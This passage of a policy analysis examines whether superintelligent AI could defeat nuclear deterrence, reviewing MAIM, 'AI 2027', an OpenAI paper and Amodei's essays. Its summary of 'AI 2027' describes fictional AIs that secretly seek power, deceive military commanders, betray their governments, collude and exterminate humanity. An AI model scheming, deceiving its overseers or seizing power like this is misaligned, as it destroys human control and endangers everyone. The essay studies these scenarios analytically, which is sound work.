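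Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later argued that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side would stand permanently ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja had already described this difference, but they saw it as a reason to stop judging MAIM against MAD, while Mazarr sees it as a reason to expect instability.

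### The nuclear claim in the reply

Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether", and return to the idea when they defend sabotage and in their conclusion. They never discuss whether submarines, mobile launchers or command systems would survive.

The omission is clearest where Hendrycks and Khoja name and answer an article by Wildeford and Delaney. The article gives three reasons to doubt that superintelligence leads to world domination: AI might advance too steadily for anyone to gain a large lead, a rival might steal the leading model, and nuclear states might harden their forces. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first by arguing that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, but they don't mention the hardening of nuclear forces.

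They do move the argument away from particular weapons, writing that the ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else matters most. This bears on the objection that defenders adapt, because a slower rival's decoys might be out of date before its missile trucks could use them. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the physics of seawater makes submarines hard to find.

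Hendrycks and Khoja don't mention Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article or Fearon's chapter, but they were replying to critics of MAIM, and the chapter may have appeared too late for them to address. The labels below are based on the opening chapters of "Superintelligence Strategy" and the reply.

| Objection | Label | What the authors wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and hit every weapon at once | Answered in part | AI might reveal submarines and locate every mobile launcher. They don't explain how an attacker would hit them all together. |
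| 2. A few survivors are enough | Set aside | They imagine a missile defence that leaves a rival unable to strike back, without considering partial success. |
| 3. Nobody can test the attack | Not addressed | They don't ask why a leader would trust it. |
| 4. Command systems are redundant, isolated or automatic | Not addressed | They mention deceiving a rival, but not backup networks or automatic retaliation. |
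| 5. Weapons can arrive by other means | Not addressed | They discuss defence only against missiles. |
| 6. The defender adapts | Answered in part | A state with superintelligence would innovate faster than its rivals. |
| 7. Organisations must build the weapons | Conceded in part | They list adapting military organisations to AI among their "wicked problems", which technical fixes can't solve. They don't say how long it would take. |

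### Whether the claim must be true or only believed

Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues implies that fear of a superweapon would be enough to make states start sabotaging each other's AI. States might also do so because they feared subnuclear dominance or an AI that nobody controlled.

Suppose a government thinks a rival's superintelligence would cost it 20 if its own nuclear deterrent survived and 100 if it did not. Sabotage would reduce the rival's chance of success by 25 percentage points, at a cost of 10. The government gains from sabotage if the expected harm is more than 40. If *q* is the probability that the deterrent fails, the condition is

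20 + 80*q* > 40

The government would therefore act if it put *q* above 25 per cent. If it also feared losing control of the AI, and valued that harm at 30, sabotage would be worthwhile even if the government were certain that its deterrent would survive, because the expected harm would be at least 50.

Delaney's review *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written after the reply, separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the view that governments should want it. He divides the prediction into three steps, with a probability for each: China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent), China responds with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States backs down (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will happen.

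Delaney lists only one reason against the first step, nuclear deterrence. Like Fearon, he relies partly on air gaps. He also thinks that even tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads usable. But because the step concerns what China expects, strong nuclear forces would make MAIM less likely only if Chinese leaders trusted them. If that trust lowered the 70 per cent estimate to 35, Delaney's overall figure would fall to about 13 per cent.

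Whether governments should want MAIM depends much more on whether nuclear forces would in fact survive superintelligence. If they would, sabotage is less necessary, because the loser of the race could still deter an invasion, but it remains dangerous, because the target could threaten nuclear retaliation. The case for MAIM would then rest mainly on the risks of loss of control and of dominance by means short of nuclear war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces, the case for stopping it is stronger, but the target would still have working nuclear weapons until it arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore can't avoid this question by saying that states will be afraid.

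### The debate in 2026

Searches up to early December 2026 found no further reply from Hendrycks, Schmidt, Wang or Khoja. *AI Frontiers* ran another essay relevant to nuclear deterrence, which a later section discusses. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cited the 2025 paper together with Abecassis, the RAND commentary, and Wildeford and Delaney.

In early 2026 Mazarr, one of the critics, acknowledged the reply but restated the RAND objections and went further on the nuclear question. He thinks the danger of superweapons that disarm other countries is "not so great". He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no state gains an absolute advantage at a single moment. Even large gains would take years to have an effect, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have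 to make things. Mazarr is arguing mostly about pace here, and says little about whether a particular submarine could hide.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. They would also gather better intelligence, stay competitive, and hide, disperse and harden their AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want those systems to stay exposed, so that rivals can stop a reckless project. Mazarr's approach would make a surprise attack less tempting, but outsiders would find it harder to stop an AI that its developers were losing control of.

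He acknowledges that leaders' perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, though he sees little sign that either government expects sudden defeat. He also concedes that all this could change if "a single, profound threshold" appeared and one side faced the possibility of strategic defeat.

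## Nuclear forces in "AI 2027" and in OpenAI's paper on international security

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out a month after "Superintelligence Strategy", which it mentions in a footnote, and was more widely read. It describes a race to superintelligence between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his coauthors first wrote the ending they thought most plausible, in which the race continues, and then a more hopeful one, in which OpenBrain slows down. They don't recommend either.

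Kokotajlo and colleagues mention nuclear deterrence only in a few sentences and footnotes.

### The question American officials ask

In "AI 2027", AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster by August 2027. DeepCent is two months behind, and its AI makes research only 10 times faster. American defence officials begin to ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead would let one side's hackers leave the other "blind and defenseless". Diplomats ask whether the United States and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence.

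Nobody in the story answers these questions. China wants an arms control treaty, but the White House prefers to extend its lead and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. The officials don't discuss whether China would respond with nuclear weapons.

### The race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them. That AI designs a successor, Agent-5, which secretly wants power for the AIs. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike". Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and both countries speed up their military build-ups. The story never establishes whether either side could carry out such a strike, but as in Mueller's argument about perception, the fear of one is enough to change what governments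 do.

The most specific idea for a disarming strike is in a footnote listing weapons that Agent-5 might offer. Undersea drones would find enemy nuclear submarines, follow them and attack "in unison" to prevent retaliation. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that this might take a few thousand drones.

If 3,000 drones were spread evenly over 30 million square miles of ocean, each would have to watch 10,000 square miles. They would do better to wait outside naval bases and follow each submarine as it left. That would allow 500 drones for each of China's six submarines. But Russia and China guard the waters near their bases, and a nuclear-powered submarine can stay at sea for months. Winter-Levy's doubts about the endurance and covert communication of underwater vehicles also apply here. The footnote doesn't address these doubts or explain how an attacker would find missile trucks on land.

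By 2029 both countries have new missile interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept, but neither attacks. The AIs on the two sides arrange a sham peace and hand power to a joint successor, which kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Drones then hunt down the survivors, including sailors on submarines. Nuclear deterrence fails because the AIs have already captured the governments that control the weapons. Earlier, Agent-5 avoided an open coup because people might still have been able to stop it, and a footnote lists their nuclear weapons as one reason they might have succeeded.

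### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds a more trustworthy one. China still fears falling permanently behind and considers going to war. A footnote here links to "Superintelligence Strategy" for the idea that the logic of mutual assured destruction partly applies to AGI.

In February 2028 the new AI, Safer-3, tells the American president that the United States could hold its AI back and let China overtake it, race until it could crush China, or make a deal. Safer-3 warns that racing might provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. China's arsenal makes racing more dangerous, but the president still chooses to race, hoping to reach a deal before any war becomes nuclear.

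The countries do sign a treaty that summer, but China's AI secretly agrees to betray its own government. When protests break out in China around 2030, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, and eventually a world government that the United States controls.

This outcome doesn't require any of the three routes past retaliation that Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguished. China's missiles could all still work, but its leaders would face a coup at home instead of an attack they could answer by destroying American cities. Nor does it require the mind control that Fearon had no reply to. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that they aren't sure even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so they describe ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well.

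However, China first has to make itself vulnerable by giving a role in its army and government to an AI it can't verify. Isolating the nuclear command system would not be enough if the leaders who gave it orders still relied on that AI for advice.

### The authors' later statements

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leader's rivals would gain AI powers too. His argument resembles the objection that defenders adapt, but it is not specific to nuclear forces. The scenario partly allows for it, since DeepCent stays only two or three months behind in the race ending.

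According to Delaney, very fast AI progress might surprise China before it could respond, but slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. In *AI 2027*, a spy gives China advance warning by passing on OpenBrain's plans. The story doesn't say whether China uses the warning to protect its submarines.

In July 2026 the same group published another scenario, *AI 2040*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, calls it a wish list, not another prediction, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), so it is poor evidence about whether the group has changed its forecast of what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal. If the deal kept the two countries roughly level, neither would have the lead that a disarming strike is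 supposed to need.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no statement that revises the nuclear passages in *AI 2027*. They did not cover the full text of *AI 2040* or Kokotajlo's long interviews about it, including 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so he may have revisited the subject there. A new date for superintelligence would not count as a revision, because an earlier date would give rivals less time to prepare but would not make their submarines easier to find.

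### OpenAI's submarine example

In *AI and International Security*, dated 6 February 2026, Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI treat the subject as a planning problem. The paper avoids predicting when AI will reach any particular level. It lists technical questions that AI companies should help governments answer, including how much AI will speed up military science.

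Their main nuclear example is the Columbia class, the twelve missile submarines that the United States plans to build to replace its current ones. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130, and the last Columbia submarine would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues say the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners could have expected by the end of that submarine's life, which implies a retirement date of around 2080.

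More generally, if research becomes *m* times faster in 2030, sensing will take 50/*m* years from then to reach the level once expected in 2080.

| Speed of research from 2030 | Level of sensing in 2040 | When sensing reaches the level expected in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | As expected in 2040 | 2080 |
| 2 times faster | As expected in 2050 | 2055 |
| 5 times faster | As expected in 2080 | 2040 |
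| 10 times faster | As expected in 2130 | 2035 |

The tenfold figure is an assumption, though it matches a goal the paper quotes from Microsoft's chief executive, to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The paper's warning doesn't depend on that figure. Even if research only doubled in speed, the submarines would face sensors around 2055 that would otherwise have arrived in 2080.

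The calculation assumes that another century of progress is possible. An appendix to *AI 2027* explains that if ordinary research would reach a physical limit in ten years, research that is 100 times faster would reach the same limit in about five weeks and then stop. Likewise, if undersea sensing would have reached its limit in 2060, a tenfold speed-up would bring it there in 2033, but the sensors imagined for 2130 would never exist. A submarine designer therefore needs to know how soon someone might invent the best possible sensor and also how good it would be, which Pruet and colleagues don't estimate.

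They do name one way that sensing might improve. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, can detect the small magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but the best-known ones need extreme cold. AI is beginning to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. The authors acknowledge that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough, which fits Sanchez's doubts about quantum sensors.

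### Slow procurement against fast research

In the submarine example, a government might discover in 2035 that submarines it ordered years earlier are much easier to find than their designers assumed, and that replacing them would take decades. Nobody launches a surprise attack in this example, so it challenges objection 1's claim that submarines are hard to find, but not its claim that an attacker would need to hit every weapon at once with a plan that nobody can test.

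It challenges objection 6 more strongly. The critics expect defenders to notice a danger and adapt, but Pruet and colleagues argue that governments lack the organisations and experience to handle a century of military science every decade. They also warn that important discoveries might happen inside a data centre, where a rival could not see them. A defender could then lose years before responding.

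But the hunter also has to buy equipment. If it invented the necessary sensor in 2035 and took 15 years to install enough of them, the submarines would be safe until 2050, though they would still have about 30 years of service left then. During those 15 years, the defender could use AI to design decoys and quieter equipment. The example is most convincing if the improvement is software for sensors already in the water, because the hunter could install it quickly while the defender still had its old hulls.

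Some countermeasures don't require a new submarine either. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the authors that enemies could find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate. A navy could respond by choosing patrol routes at random, like the general in Fearon's example who tosses a coin.

The authors think the speed of the change also affects the risk of war, because a state that expects a sudden defeat has more reason to attack a rival's AI programme than one that believes it has time to respond. The submarine example falls between these cases, since ten years is much longer than a crisis usually lasts but is a short time for building ships. The authors discuss pre-emptive attacks on AI but don't consider whether the leading state would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

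### Nuclear specialists and the seven objections

"AI 2027" cites no nuclear specialist in its passages on nuclear forces. Pruet and colleagues draw on much more nuclear expertise in OpenAI's paper. They cite the nuclear strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, and a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how technology is making nuclear forces more vulnerable. They also interviewed the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and a former head of the US government's nuclear weapons programmes. Neither text is a reply to Fearon or to Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Pruet and colleagues cite the volume that contains Fearon's chapter but don't discuss his objections, and they don't cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article.

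| Objection | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Pruet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and hit every weapon at once | Answered in part: drones would follow submarines and attack together | Answered in part: better sensors might find submarines |
| 2. A few survivors are enough | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 3. Nobody can test the attack | Not addressed: Agent-5 excels in war games, but nobody asks whether a real strike would work | Not addressed |
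| 4. Command systems are redundant, isolated or automatic | Not addressed: China's AI betrays it, but the story doesn't mention its nuclear command system | Not addressed: they warn about broken encryption, but not about backups or automatic retaliation |
| 5. Weapons can arrive by other means | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 6. The defender adapts | Conceded in part: both sides build missiles that are harder to intercept | Answered: research may move faster than a state can replace its submarines |
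| 7. Organisations must build the weapons | Answered: AI directs the factories and governments waive regulations | Conceded: several interviewees think adoption matters most |

The two texts make nearly opposite assumptions about objection 7. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AIs convert factories about five times faster than countries did in the Second World War, and produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That economy could build thousands of undersea drones, but it could probably also replace submarines much faster than OpenAI's paper assumes. If procurement stays as slow as the paper expects, old submarines stay in service for decades, but the drones meant to hunt them also take longer to arrive.

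## Dario Amodei's treatment of the nuclear objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked whether nuclear weapons could protect a country at all against a rival with much better AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the 38-page essay when it came out on 26 January, eleven days before the paper in which Anthropic's competitor OpenAI examined how long submarines would stay hidden. Amodei's earlier essay on AI and world politics had recommended military superiority over autocracies without mentioning their nuclear weapons.

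### A coalition with military superiority

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, is mainly about what AI could do for health, poverty and democracy. He dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

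Amodei recommends an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then-unpublished RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the carrot). Its worst adversaries would become more and more isolated, until giving up the competition was better for them than facing a superior enemy. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

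Amodei never says in the essay what would happen if one of those adversaries had nuclear weapons. He mentions nuclear technology only when he compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and when he cites nuclear power as a technology that society has held back.

The comparison with 1991 makes this omission more important. When the Soviet Union broke up that year, it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, most of which Russia kept. Russia therefore still had a working deterrent during the American superiority of the 1990s. A coalition could gain the same kind of superiority over China without disarming it, but China's deterrent would limit what the coalition could force it to do.

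In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. One of Amodei's reasons for wanting a lead did not depend on defeating anyone. In early 2025 he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead over China, the United States might spend six months of it making its own AI safe.

### The objection Amodei raises against his own view

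In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that a government with powerful AI could dominate its own people and then other countries. He lists four tools it might use: autonomous drones, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He thinks that if only one country's armed forces had such an AI, a war against that country might resemble one between humans and mice. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also discusses democracies, other states with large data centres, and AI companies.

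Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei then presents nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt his own fears, and he puts it first among the possible objections. A country facing conquest by drones could threaten a nuclear response. He is "not totally sure we can be confident" in that threat, because powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Or an attacker might take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving the victim no clear moment to retaliate. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible and that deterrence may still work, but thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk.

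Amodei attributes the objection to "some people" and names no nuclear critic. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article had appeared five months earlier and Fearon's chapter four months earlier, but nothing in the passage shows that he had read either. He thanks Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Winter-Levy works, for comments on a draft, but this connection is too indirect to treat the passage as a reply to Winter-Levy.

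### Submarines, crews and satellites

Amodei gives the threat to submarines half a sentence and doesn't say how an AI would find them. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, contains some of the best reasons for doubt. He wrote there that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and that physical laws, missing data and the time it takes to build hardware limit what it can do. He gave the example of particle physicists, who lack the data to choose between their theories. Being far more intelligent might help them mainly by letting them build a bigger accelerator sooner. A submarine hunter has a similar problem if the submarine's sound never reaches a sensor. Better analysis can't recover a signal that nobody recorded, so the hunter would need more or better sensors in the water.

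He also expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He guessed that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace. If undersea sensing advanced at the same rate, a state with a two-year lead would gain about 20 years of progress before its rival had comparable AI. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least that long without such a speed-up. On these assumptions, the leading state would only just have reached the end of Stefanick's forecast when its rival caught up, and it would still have to install the sensors. However, sonar may not advance at the same rate as biology, and the lead might grow.

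The suggestion about operators is more modest than the mind control that Fearon couldn't answer, so it is harder to dismiss. States often require several people to agree to a launch. This protects against a crew member who wants to start a war, but it also means an attacker may need to win over only one person to stop a launch.

Suppose six submarines are at sea, and each needs four people to launch its missiles, any one of whom can prevent the launch. If an influence operation had won over a fifth of those people at random, about 59 per cent of the submarines would fail to fire on average, but the chance that all six would fail is only about 4 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all six from firing, the attacker would need to win over about 70 per cent of the people. It would probably have to do this before the submarines left port, and anyone who reported the approach could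 expose the operation. Amodei thinks AI could brainwash many people if it knew them for months or years, but a navy can limit which AI systems its crews use.

Hacking the warning satellites would do less than either of these. It could prevent launch on warning, which would endanger missiles in silos, but it would not reveal where any submarine was. Even if an attacker destroyed every American silo and bomber, the submarines at sea would survive. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so hacking the satellites would hardly weaken its deterrent. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, so it would be more vulnerable.

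Amodei lists these as three separate possibilities, but an attacker would need more than one. Blinding satellites helps only if something else neutralizes the submarines, and finding the submarines leaves land-based missiles intact. He doesn't describe a plan for combining them.

### Conquest with no clear moment to retaliate

Most of the nuclear critics' objections don't apply to conquest by surveillance and propaganda, because a country's missile submarines could all survive and still fail to deter it. No government would credibly threaten to destroy a city over a misleading video or a hacked telephone network. If a rival gained influence through thousands of such acts, each too small to justify a nuclear response, the victim might never find the right time to threaten one. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes a takeover of this kind, and a later essay discusses gradual coercion in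 more detail.

Surveillance can identify a country's dissidents without giving a foreign power any way to arrest them. A government that spies on its own people already has police and prisons, but a foreign attacker would need to win over the victim's government, replace it, or find enough people inside the country to carry out its orders. Amodei's argument is therefore more convincing about how a dictatorship could entrench itself at home than about how it could conquer a distant nuclear power.

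A rival might recruit collaborators through propaganda. Amodei expects a personal AI that learned a user's opinions over years to be far more persuasive than today's social media. Democracies might be more exposed than China, which already restricts foreign online services. But a democracy could respond without nuclear weapons, for example by banning the rival's AI from its market. Such a response would work only if the democracy recognised the danger while its institutions could still act.

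### The footnote on calling a bluff

In a footnote, Amodei adds that an attacker might call the defender's bluff even if all the defender's nuclear weapons worked. He isn't sure that a democracy would use them against a drone swarm, even if the swarm had a substantial chance of conquering the country. He suggests that drone swarms could become a new category, between conventional and nuclear attacks in severity.

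Russia's experience partly supports this. Its 2024 doctrine lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions for nuclear use. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia, sometimes in a single night, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. But those attacks did not threaten to conquer Russia. A swarm that did would endanger the state's survival, and strategists generally find nuclear threats most believable in that situation.

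The threat could deter even an attacker that thought it was probably a bluff. Suppose conquest is worth 100 to the attacker if the victim does not retaliate, and the attacker loses 1,000 if the victim does. The attacker would expect to lose by invading if it thought the chance of retaliation was more than about 9 per cent.

The footnote's argument is more worrying if the drones could win quickly and kill few people. They might capture a government before it decided how to respond, or leave it to choose between surrendering and killing millions in response to a few deaths. A defender could prepare by deciding in advance what it would treat as an attempt at conquest. It would then have to persuade the attacker that it was serious, and avoid starting a nuclear war over a smaller raid.

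In the same footnote, Amodei warns that states might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works, and that this could be destabilising. If an attacker thought its AI could disarm a rival, but the rival trusted its own weapons, neither would have much reason to back down in a crisis. This resembles the argument about perception in the volume that Mitre and Predd helped edit. Amodei gives the risk one sentence and doesn't ask whether the democratic lead he recommends could cause such a disagreement.

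### What the precautionary argument supports

Amodei concedes that the deterrent may hold, so his conclusion depends on the precautionary argument that even a small chance of permanent conquest can justify preparing for it. This is reasonable, but it takes much less evidence to justify a defender's worry than to justify an attack. Suppose both sides thought there was an 80 per cent chance that enough American weapons would survive a first strike. American planners would be right to be alarmed, but a Chinese leader would expect an attack to end in disaster four times out of five. Deterrence can therefore work very well even when the defender is "not totally sure" that it will, because the attacker isn't sure either.

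Precaution most strongly supports measures that would be useful whether or not deterrence fails. In another footnote, Amodei says nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure. Fearon recommends much the same. But Amodei warns against relying on more secure deterrents, since nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or "which defenses, if any, will work against it".

Some defences depend on guessing what the AI will invent, but others, such as single-use codes and randomly chosen patrol routes, do not, although they don't make a nuclear force invulnerable. Fearon's complaint about Calvinball also applies here.

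Refusing to sell chips to China also fits the precautionary argument fairly well. Amodei says he would support this even if powerful AI were much further away, and he thinks the lead would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. The policy still carries some risk, because it gives China a reason to fear falling behind.

Military predominance is a much larger step. Amodei writes that at some level democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and that a coalition with a dominant position in AI could contain them and limit their abuses. Such a policy creates risks as well as reducing them. Suppose it removed a 10 per cent chance that China would conquer the United States, but frightened China into considering a nuclear attack before the coalition became dominant. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the policy would make the United States safer only if it raised the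 chance of that attack by less than 10 percentage points. Amodei estimates neither probability, so his argument from high stakes can't show which policy is more cautious.

He also uses different standards of evidence within the essay. An unproven possibility about nuclear deterrence is enough for him to recommend action, but he wants stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" from AI before governments go much beyond limited rules. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a related complaint from Harlan Stewart, who says Amodei reversed Anthropic's earlier position that developers should assume the worst until they had evidence of safety. Amodei could reply that export controls have few downsides, whereas badly designed regulation could do harm and provoke a backlash. That reply defends export controls better than it defends an effort to outclass nuclear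 powers.

### Whether the argument applies to a democratic lead

Chinese leaders could repeat almost every step of Amodei's reply. If the United States can't be sure that its nuclear weapons would stop a China with powerful AI, China has similar grounds to doubt that its own would stop a United States with powerful AI. Its leaders could argue that American AI might find their six submarines, influence their missile crews, blind their new warning satellites or turn their citizens against them. They could then conclude that the stakes were too high to let the United States lead.

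Amodei treats the two cases differently because he thinks powerful AI in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship, while democracies have courts, laws and elections that can restrain its use. He also recognises that democracies could abuse AI, and ranks those with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about. These are reasons to prefer that a democracy leads, but they don't give Chinese leaders a reason to accept it, and deterrence depends on what those leaders would do. Mowshowitz remarks that the United States also plans to use AI to gain power, and that it is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

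Some of Amodei's proposals would make Chinese leaders more afraid. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also mentions a stronger version of his position, in which people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would at least have left China alone. A government that thought its rivals wanted to remove it could make a more credible nuclear threat than it could over trade or Taiwan, because it would consider its survival at stake.

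Amodei therefore faces a version of Goldstein and Salib's dilemma. A coalition could not safely force China to change how it treats its own people if China's deterrent would survive, but if the deterrent would fail, China would have a strong reason to act first. The incentive in his earlier essay could reduce this danger if China trusted the offer, but he doesn't explain why China would trust it once the coalition had the power to break its promises.

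### How his reply compares with the critics' objections

The labels below cover both essays. On command systems, they are more favourable to Amodei than to the earlier authors, because he names specific ways to interfere with those systems.

| Objection | Label | What Amodei wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and hit every weapon at once | Answered in part | AI might find and strike submarines. He doesn't discuss missile trucks or hitting everything together. |
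| 2. A few survivors are enough | Not addressed | He questions whether a defender would use its weapons, not how many would have to survive. |
| 3. Nobody can test the attack | Not addressed | He discusses the defender's doubts but not the attacker's. |
| 4. Command systems are redundant, isolated or automatic | Answered in part | AI might influence operators and hack satellites. He doesn't mention backups or automatic retaliation. |
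| 5. Weapons can arrive by other means | Not addressed | He doesn't discuss how a nuclear response would reach the attacker. |
| 6. The defender adapts | Conceded in part, and answered | Democracies should harden their forces, but countermeasures to AI weapons may need comparably powerful AI. |
| 7. Organisations must build the weapons | Conceded in part | Building hardware limits how fast AI can change the world, though AI could speed up drone production. |

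Amodei's answer on adaptation is his most developed. He raises it as a separate objection, about countermeasures in general, and replies that a country without powerful AI could not match its rival's drones or cyberattacks. He adds that the leading country's AI might help build its successor and so increase that country's lead. His argument is plausible for a contest between two drone armies but less so for nuclear forces, where netting, dummy launchers and random patrol routes can help a defender with worse AI.

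### Later statements

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published *2028*, a policy paper that calls for democracies to secure an AI lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes an "overwhelming AI advantage" as a powerful deterrent to aggression, but doesn't discuss China's nuclear forces. *2028* rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, which makes a sudden disarming strike less central to its case. It also says that a state could deploy a new AI capability, such as better targeting or drone coordination, within weeks. This answers the objection about slow organisations well when the capability is software, but not when it needs new hardware.

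Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising, partly because companies under pressure might neglect safety. But a large lead could also be destabilising if it produced the fear Brundage describes, that of losing a deterrent.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei returns to world politics. He likens AI to nuclear weapons in importance, "but potentially even more so", and says a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The swordsmen, like Iraq in Aschenbrenner's comparison, have no nuclear weapons. Amodei again proposes a coalition of democracies, this time one whose members would defend one another with AI and share drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. He doesn't say whether a nuclear-armed rival could deter the coalition, or whether the coalition's own nuclear weapons would still protect it.

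By then he thought the evidence of danger from AI was strong enough to justify binding regulation, including mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. This narrows the gap between the evidence he requires for regulation and the evidence he requires for military policy. Searches up to early December 2026 found no later statement in which he revisits the nuclear deterrent.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the alliances and export controls in the June essay as Cold War logic. But Cold War strategists also came to value a rival's ability to retaliate, because a government that trusted its own deterrent had less reason to strike first. Neither the June essay nor the two before it discusses whether democracies might be safer if China's deterrent remained secure.

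## The speed argument put to the critics

Most of the AI writers answer the objection that defenders adapt in a similar way, by arguing that AI might improve faster than a rival can respond. Decoys, netting and quieter submarines take time to build, so a sudden jump in one state's AI could leave a rival exposed until these defences were ready. Luisa Rodriguez put this argument to Winter-Levy and Lalwani near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview. They recorded it in November 2025, although it came out in March 2026, so they were not answering Amodei's January essay or OpenAI's paper on submarines.

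### Why the pace might matter

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, whose author expects superintelligence, sets out the argument most clearly. Earlier weapons also threatened deterrence. Long-range missiles could destroy a city on another continent, and a single missile could eventually carry more than ten warheads. But each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to protect its forces.

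The author then imagines that the United States had acquired a fully developed long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union diversified its forces, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to attack first. The author expects AI to create such gaps by automating military research, which could put one state years or even decades ahead. This explains why a sudden jump would be dangerous, but not why it would include a way to find submarines.

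A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a slower state could not keep up by spying, because leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace. If the leader's research ran 100 times faster than normal, and a rival needed six months to steal and copy an invention, the leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress in that time. The argument is weaker if the spies steal the AI itself, because the rival could then speed up its own research, provided it had enough chips to run the AI.

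### What Winter-Levy and Lalwani conceded

Rodriguez asked about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy replied that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, the state's nuclear forces are temporarily less secure than usual. He added that this could happen even without a fast takeoff if the threatened government was slow to act. Lalwani said that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence.

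Before Rodriguez raised the point, Winter-Levy and Lalwani had already accepted in their *Foreign Affairs* article that fully automated AI research might produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities and threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict.

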